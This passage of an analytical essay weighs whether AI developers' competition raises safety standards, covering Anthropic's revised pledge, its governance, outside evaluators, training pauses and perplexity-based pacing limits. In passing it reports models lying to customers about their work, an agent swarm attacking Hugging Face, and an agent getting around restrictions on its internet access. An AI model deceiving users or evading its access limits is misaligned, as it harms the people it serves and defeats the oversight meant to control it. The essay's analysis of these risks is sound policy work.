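Meta's 17-month delay is a problem for the premise that all this happens before serious harm occurs (premise 6). In September 2026, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. If he is right, a practice that takes 17 months to reach a major rival could arrive too late. Practices that also improve the product, such as training from human feedback, probably spread faster because rivals lose customers until they adopt them.

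### The least careful developer

Even if safer practices spread quickly, they may not reach every developer. Critics of the race to the top call this the adoption problem. When a model lies to paying customers about its work, the customers complain, and the developer hurries to fix the lying before a rival does. That pressure makes developers safer in some respects, but it doesn't get all of them to adopt practices that are safe enough.

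Suppose four large developers each have 24% of the market and a 2% chance of causing a disaster this year. A fifth has 4% of the market and a 4% chance. By next year, the four have improved their safeguards and halved their risk to 1% each. The fifth has kept the same safeguards but made its models more capable, so its risk has doubled to 8%.

| | This year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Risk at each large developer | 2% | 1% |
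| Risk at the fifth developer | 4% | 8% |
| Average risk, weighted by market share | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Chance that at least one causes a disaster | 11.5% | 11.6% |

The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.98⁴ × 0.96 (about 11.5%) this year and 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.92 (about 11.6%) next year. It stays almost the same even though average risk, weighted by customers, falls by more than a third. If the four large developers eliminated their own risk, the fifth would still leave an 8% chance of disaster. Halving the fifth developer's risk instead would bring the total down to 7.8%, although that developer serves only one customer in 25.

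The calculation assumes that careful developers can't protect anyone from a careless one. Amodei thinks they can, because well-built AI is likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. For example, a careful developer's model might find and fix flaws in hospital software before a careless developer's model could exploit them. Market selection could also help by leaving the careless developer too poor to train a dangerous model, unless a rich owner or a government funds it.

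The critics propose a legal minimum for every developer, with competition encouraging some to exceed it. Anthropic also supports such laws and doesn't appear to have claimed that the race to the top is enough by itself.

### The pledge Anthropic dropped

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up, but it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Axios reported that the company now says it will delay development as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Anthropic could therefore continue development in a close race.

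Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*). He argued that the world would be no safer if one developer paused while the others rushed on. Anthropic repeated the point in June, when it argued for a pause coordinated among the leading developers (The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*). In place of the old pledge, Anthropic publishes safety goals, grades its own progress towards them, and describes the precautions it thinks the whole industry would need. Supporters of the change hope this openness will help outside auditors and lawmakers.

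Tech Trenches, a software commentator's blog, accepts Kaplan's logic but objects that Anthropic replaced a rule that could have prevented a release with one that only requires documenting it. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic is the most striking example because it talked so much about safety. He blames the companies for the race because they could have pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

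Kaplan's reasoning resembles the replacement argument and may still be correct, since one company's pause achieves little if several equally capable rivals continue. But the new rule makes Anthropic's caution depend on how close its rivals are. A careless developer that catches up can make Anthropic less careful, which is the reverse of the race to the top, where a careful developer leads its rivals to become more careful.

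Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned the same month. He wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most" (Landymore, *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*). Sharma gave no examples, so the letter shows that one senior employee felt such pressure, but not what effect the pressure had.

At the end of the year, Anthropic seems to have done more than its new rule required. It delayed the start of training by six weeks, from November to January, though it hardly had a significant lead, judging by Amodei's account of the race, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is continuing small-scale research and says it will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready in January.

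Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* replies that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, so outsiders can't check how long the delay was. The blog's writer still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the S-1 prospectus had also mentioned a delay, and a false statement there carries legal risk.

### Who controls Anthropic

In the Price equation, a small decline in a growing company's standards can cancel a year of gains from market selection. Anthropic has three arrangements that could prevent such a decline.

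Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation protects directors who put safety ahead of profit, but does little to make them do so. Under the law of Delaware, where the company is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue directors for neglecting the public interest, so a patient harmed by an AI-assisted attack on a hospital could not use that law. OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since 2025, so the legal form can't explain any difference between the two companies.

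Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of people with no financial stake in the company who can choose a majority of its directors. After reading the S-1, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Other critics point out that the directors it selects will face much the same commercial pressures as the rest of the board.

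The founders also hold a special Class F share. Mowshowitz expects it to let them largely run Anthropic until enough of them leave, when control would pass to the trust. An outside investor who wants faster releases therefore can't buy enough shares to replace Amodei. But if the founders became less cautious, outsiders would have little power to stop them. Much would then depend on the employees. They own shares that could lose value if the company slowed down, but many of them joined because of its mission.

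OpenAI's history shows how staff can limit a board's power. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Altman. More than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but they couldn't keep him out without risking the loss of most of the staff. Anthropic's trust might have the same problem if it tried to slow the company down against the wishes of its founders and staff.

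### The charge that Anthropic speeds up the race

Anthropic could keep all its standards and still make AI more dangerous by making its rivals hurry. In the race models described earlier, extra competitors and narrow leads increase the risk of disaster. Shaya Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026) that this has happened. Zarkesh resigned in the late summer of 2026, partly from doubt that the world was better off with the company in it.

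According to the letter, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to make AI more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and later came to see it as desirable to progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. Zarkesh thinks the company sped up the race with its own models and by pushing OpenAI and Google to focus on self-improvement. It also helped Chinese developers, who could train their models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (distillation).

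Zarkesh's explanation is a problem for premise 5, that the conduct survives the firm's growth, because it doesn't rely on greed. People who believe that their company will do more good than its rivals have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, which they can use to justify compromises on safety. They also have a reason to think badly of their rivals, because a trustworthy OpenAI would weaken the case for racing against it. Zarkesh believes that this distrust has held back cooperation. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) infers from the letter that this distrust may also weaken the race to the top, since Anthropic's example may have little effect on companies that it doesn't trust or work with.

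Mowshowitz says Anthropic is running both a race to superintelligence and a race to the top, and drawing its rivals into both. He considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low. He interprets the S-1 to mean that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

Amodei accepts that there is "a real tension", because a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards but its lead also accelerates the field. He responds that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead to follow its mission. For example, it held back Mythos from February to June 2026, which he said probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that the total risk can be lower with a company like Anthropic than without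 one. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a good deal of credit for its safety research and recent sacrifices, but finds it hard to justify the company's overall effect.

Suppose dangerous AI would arrive in five years without Anthropic and in four years with it. That leaves a fifth less time to prepare, so safety research would have to go 25% faster just to get as much done. To settle their disagreement, the two sides would need to measure how much Anthropic has changed the arrival date and the pace of safety research, and nobody has reliable figures for either.

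Research may also be more useful later in the race. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of the time to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. If a month of research on today's models is as useful as several months on 2023 models, early acceleration did less harm than the calculation suggests. That helps Anthropic's case only if developers now slow down and use the time for research.

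### Evaluators and pauses

In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every leading developer give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed to do so whether or not others followed. Altman soon said it was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

OpenAI agreed too quickly to have lost any recruits or customers over the issue, though it may have feared losing them. It may also have been responding to the same worries as Anthropic. Altman said the pace of development had been a major topic inside OpenAI for weeks. Days before Amodei's essay, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, favoured both a voluntary slowdown and binding rules. Employees of both companies were publicly asking former colleagues whether they still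 wanted to work on technology that could cause a catastrophe.

Before the end of the month, six companies had promised independent evaluation in the White House Accord. By mid-October, Anthropic had given six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal systems, and OpenAI had promised something similar (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). Rivals can copy a promise in a few days, but its value depends on the details of the access.

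Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Under the final terms of its agreement with METR, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove certain kinds of information, and METR can object in public. The developers still choose their own evaluators, as Gujarat's factories used to choose their auditors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) tries to address this by saying that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate.

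METR tested the arrangement soon afterward, in November, when it published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could accelerate other developers. Withholding it could make the race safer, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell which reason mattered more.

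The year's pauses in training look less like copying. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Amodei says that no incident prompted Anthropic's delay two months later. Still, a developer can lose less ground by pausing if a rival pauses too. If two equally advanced companies each lose six weeks, neither falls behind the other, though a third company may catch up with both. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, say that the September pause put the company at a real competitive disadvantage, and that without shared standards a company that slows down can't know whether its rivals are doing the same.

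### Proposals for a common pace

On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough (The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*). The limits would rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, a word or part of a word:

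perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave that token a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, the same as if it were guessing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a perplexity that developers agreed not to go below.

OpenAI published its perplexity figures, which showed competitors how its training was progressing. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes this but points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being released almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress between them came from later stages of training, which perplexity doesn't measure, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress. Scores also depend on how each developer divides text into tokens,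 which makes them hard to compare across companies.

Amodei published five principles for legislation on 30 November, covering risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and the general pace of development. OpenAI published its essay a few hours later. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* compares the two plans.

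| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who would set the limits | Lawmakers | Developers, by agreement |
| Main limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor | A cap on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, which rises as safeguards improve |
| Who would check | Public agencies or licensed testers, with the power to block training or release | Not specified |

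Anthropic is also trying a 14-day version of the wait on itself. During that time, it will use a new frontier model for safety and security research, but not to make future models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

Zarkesh calls OpenAI's disclosure "a true olive branch" because the company gave away closely guarded information without assurance that its rivals would do the same, but also says that OpenAI may expect limits based on perplexity to suit its competitive position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. On this measure of openness, Anthropic, which named the "race to the top", was behind OpenAI.

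### Copying, coordination or outside pressure

A developer that copies a rival's practice expects to gain by it and doesn't need anyone else to follow. In coordination, each developer slows down on the understanding that the others will too. The embedded evaluators partly resemble copying, since Anthropic committed first and OpenAI followed. The pacing proposals are attempts at coordination. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that, apart from using evaluators, Anthropic won't pace itself unless the whole industry does. Anthropic's later six-week delay went somewhat further than that.

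Government pressure has been part of both. Altman said discussing perplexity could further the goals of the White House Accord, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in calling for common*. The accord is voluntary, but a company may prefer helping to write shared standards to waiting for a law. Staff have also pressed for a slower pace. If companies respond because they fear losing engineers, that supports the race-to-the-top argument, which relies on the same fear.

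Some critics doubt that the developers want to slow down at all. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said of Anthropic's June proposal, "I don’t think it’s a genuine call to slow down", in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. An offer to slow down only if rivals agree can be cheap. If slowing down would cost a developer $1 billion and its rivals have a 10% chance of agreeing, the offer's expected cost is $100 million, and the developer gets good publicity immediately. Actions that put a company at a disadvantage whatever its rivals do, such as publishing sensitive figures or delaying a model, are better evidence of its intentions.

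Anthropic and OpenAI's interest in coordination also counts against the selection argument on the question of speed. Cadbury didn't need Fry's consent to sell pure cocoa, because customers wanted it. If slowing down brought in enough customers, staff or investors, a developer could do it alone and gain on its rivals. Both companies say they lose ground by slowing down. An agreement between them to hold back their products could also break competition law. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.
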